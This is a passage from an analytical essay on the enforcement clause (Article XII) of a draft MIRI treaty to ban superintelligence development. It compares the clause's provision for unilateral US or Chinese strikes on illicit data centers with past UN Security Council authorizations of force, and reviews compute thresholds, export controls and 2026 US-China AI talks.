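| Who decides? | The Council permits force; the United States decides whether and when to use it | The United States |
| Who acts? | The United States and any states that join it | The United States, or any other party with the means |
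| Who can stop it? | The United States; the Council, if no permanent member vetoes the decision | The United States; "the coalition", by certifying that the threat has ended |
| Who answers for the harm? | The states that took part, if a court will hear the case | The United States, before a council on which it has a veto |

The facts would be easier to establish than in Iraq in one respect, because under Article II of the draft, anyone who trains AI above the limit without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. A country that repeated that training run without permission would be assumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

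The head of the technical body can also change the limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change lasts thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. A country outside the treaty could therefore become a target because of a rule changed only days earlier.

At the Security Council, the US government would have to win eight other votes and avoid a veto. China might insist on an end date or on sending its own observers, much as the Soviet Union pressed for a later deadline in 1990. Article XII lets the United States act without this bargaining. Once the attack begins, acting under Article XII and acting with Council authorization look much more alike.

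Article XII does not specify which part of the coalition certifies that the threat has ended. The United States could block certification by either body, by withholding its consent in the Executive Council or vetoing the technical body's decision. This would be equivalent to the reverse veto that kept Resolution 678 in force, although Scher and colleagues do not discuss it. The surrender or destruction of the chips should also end the action, but someone would have to verify it first.

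The same voting rule weakens the review, because the Executive Council could not condemn an unnecessary attack by either of its two members without that member's agreement. It could condemn such an attack by India or Israel, if those countries had joined.

If an attack on the power supply shut down a hospital, the patients' families would have no claims procedure under Article XII, and they could not take the United States to the European Court of Human Rights. The parties promise to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This promise is looser than the law of war, which would still apply and which forbids attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm.

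Article XII sets narrower aims than Resolution 678. A commander who has publicly named a data center as the target, promised to stop when the chips are gone and ruled out regime change has much less room to expand the mission than one told to restore peace "in the area". Destroying a building also takes less time than protecting a population, as NATO tried to do in Libya, which leaves less time for the aims to change.

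But a promise to hit only one kind of building does not limit how many times the attacker will strike. The country could rebuild, and its engineers would still know how. The air strikes on Iran in June 2025 also had limited targets. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again eight months later, and ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) still referred to a "stalled war" there in September.

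### A permanent member as the violator

If the secret data center were in China, China would veto any Security Council resolution against it. The General Assembly could recommend measures, as it did over Korea, but it could not force anyone to carry them out against a nuclear power.

The Executive Council would be no more effective, because it needs consensus to inspect a suspected site, find a violation or call for sanctions. Article III makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so China could block all three, as could the United States if the data center were in Nevada.

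The other member could still attack on its own under Article XII. Every party promises not to retaliate against a "measured" protective action or treat it as a provocation. But a government that had secretly broken the treaty's main rule seems unlikely to keep this promise while under missile attack.

That leaves the mutual threat that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, which they think could keep both sides from racing. Katzke and Futerman worry more that it might fail because a state attacks in the mistaken belief that it can keep the war limited. Acheson's objection to Baruch also applies here. The treaty could usefully give each side earlier warning that the other was cheating, but punishing a great power would still mean war.

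Russia, Britain and France have vetoes in the Security Council but would have no seats on the Executive Council at first. The United States and China could find them in violation and recommend an attack. Nuclear weapons would probably protect all three in practice, but it is not obvious why they would join on those terms.

In both cases the rules formally apply to every state, but only a state with neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful protector has much reason to fear an attack. The Security Council already works this way. The MIRI draft would reduce the number of privileged states from five to two and remove the vote before an attack.

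### What would push decisions toward the strongest states

The technical body would have inspectors but no soldiers, so it would depend on national forces even more than the UN does. The United States and China are among the few countries that could find and destroy a hidden data center abroad, and they also have the most to lose if another country catches up. Under the draft, they could keep using their existing models while stopping others from training better ones. They would also have to stop training better models, which is a real sacrifice, but they would do so while ahead of every other country.

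Most countries have had little part in writing rules for AI so far. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, cites a UN advisory body's finding that seven wealthy countries belonged to all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI and more than a hundred countries belonged to none. Governments that did not help write a rule may see its enforcement as an attempt to keep them down, however serious the danger is.

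Secrecy would make it hard to dispute the enforcers' claims. The draft relies mainly on national intelligence services for information about hidden projects. The technical body must give everything it learns to the United States and China, but not to the other parties. Before the invasion of Iraq, other Council members could compare US and British claims with the reports of UN inspectors. A country outside the AI treaty would have no duty to admit inspectors, and the evidence might consist of intercepted messages and a satellite image showing heat from a building's roof.

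Urgency is the usual argument for letting states act first, and some arithmetic helps here. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips run at half that speed, they would take this long to reach the banned level and a level a hundred times higher:

| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.4 years |
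| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 7.7 months |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

In the example with 10,000 chips, the run would pass the legal limit in less than three days, while the draft gives an accused party five days to explain itself. But a run that passes the limit has not necessarily produced superintelligence. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins, and a much larger run would take months. The Security Council can also vote quickly when its members want to, as it did when it recommended force in Korea two days after the invasion. A government that says there is no time for a vote may therefore be avoiding one it expects to lose.

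Enforcement gets harder if AI research continues somewhere. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹. Enforcers would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban the research as well. The same trend suggests how a mandate to destroy a few large data centers could grow into a far more intrusive one.

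The draft would also make acting alone less risky. Parties must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against states outside the treaty, and they may not impose sanctions on a party for a measured protective action. If Voeten's bargaining model of the Security Council also holds for an AI treaty, an attacker that risks so little by acting alone has less reason to accept limits.

### The replies, and what might hold drift back

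Scher and colleagues would answer that the danger exists with or without Article XII. No agreement, they write, can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They spelled out the rules because the threat of force is central to the agreement and a written article can include limits that an unspoken threat does not. This is a good argument for the public statement and the ban on regime change, but it does not explain why the treaty should forbid sanctions against the attacker, or why the attacker needs no one else's approval even when there is time to seek it.

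They also respond to the fear that tracking chips and researchers under the treaty would help authoritarian governments. They expect that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. Narrow powers, shared control and transparency could limit abuse in the meantime. Someone who thinks superintelligence is close and likely to kill everyone will find this persuasive, and may accept a good deal of domination by Washington and Beijing in exchange for the treaty. For everyone else, it matters more whether the treaty could work with stricter controls on its enforcers.

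Export controls are the most promising of these, because they could make force unnecessary in most cases. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that advanced AI chips depend on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the smallest circuits. If the United States, China and their close allies joined the agreement, a country outside it could hardly make such chips itself, and its existing ones would slowly wear out. The team also proposes offering access to supervised computers as a reason to join.

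This would give smaller states some influence. The Netherlands and Taiwan could delay or refuse to cooperate, much as Saudi Arabia could have refused the use of its bases in 1990. But they would have influence only over the supply of chips, and the United States would not need their permission to bomb smuggled chips it had found.

Inspectors can help before an attack if governments take their findings seriously, although inspectors in Iraq could not prevent the invasion. The draft allows up to twenty surprise inspections a year in each party's territory if the Executive Council agrees, with access within 24 hours. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a data center and report only whether it was breaking the rules, without revealing military or commercial secrets. That might persuade a suspicious government to allow inspections.

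The biggest difference from Korea and Kuwait, where one state led, is that the two leaders would be rivals. China and the United States would each have the intelligence services to test the other's claims and a motive to expose false ones. But Article XII lets either of them attack without the other's consent, so this advantage is lost. If both had to approve an attack on a third country in advance, their rivalry would become a real check. However, each could then protect its friends, as permanent members do now.

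Rivals can also make deals, as Washington did with Moscow over Kuwait. Two governments that had jointly banned a technology for everyone might find it easy to tolerate each other's attacks on weaker countries, which would then have nobody to appeal to.

Such a partnership might also break up. *The Coalition* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares the agreement to military alliances between rivals, including the one that defeated Nazi Germany. It notes that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and concedes that the danger from AI is less clear than an invading army. The victors of 1945 soon failed to agree even on forces for the Security Council, and MIRI's treaty might have to last for decades.

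An expiry date on military action would help limit drift. The draft treaty already has a thirty-day rule for emergency changes to the training limit, but Article XII sets no such period for a military campaign. The same thirty days could apply to protective actions, so that an attacker would need the other council member's agreement to continue after that. Few military operations against a single data center should need longer. The United States and China might refuse this limit, and the treaty cannot work without them.

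States could also consent to intervention in advance. Political theorists have suggested this for fragile democracies, whose governments could sign contracts allowing chosen states to intervene after a violent coup. The Security Council could cancel a contract by a procedural vote, which is not subject to the veto. The intervening states would have to let independent investigators in afterward.

A country joining the AI treaty could agree which states may disable its data centers and what kind of finding must come first. That would be a better legal basis than pre-emptive self-defense. The procedural vote would also avoid the reverse veto, although a permanent member might dispute that the vote was procedural. But some lawyers doubt that a state can consent in advance to force against itself. The original idea also let a legitimate government withdraw its consent at any time, whereas the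 MIRI draft would keep a country subject to attack even after it had left. And consent does not justify an attack on a country that never joined, which was the problem to begin with.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at a summit in Washington in September 2026. They set up what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to hold its next exchange by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The name is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese version refers simply to an AI dialogue.

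The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). MIRI's plan for reaching its treaty puts secure channels between senior officials in the second stage, well before any limits on training. In a crisis over a suspected data center, one side could use such a channel to ask for an explanation before it attacked, though the other side would not be obliged to answer truthfully.

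Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. The agreement covers how armed forces use AI but does not limit how powerful AI may become.

MIRI's proposal assumes that the US and Chinese governments will both come to see superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Xi said at the Washington summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. As long as they disagree about the danger, they are unlikely to agree on when to bomb a third country's data center, and either might still decide to bomb one alone.
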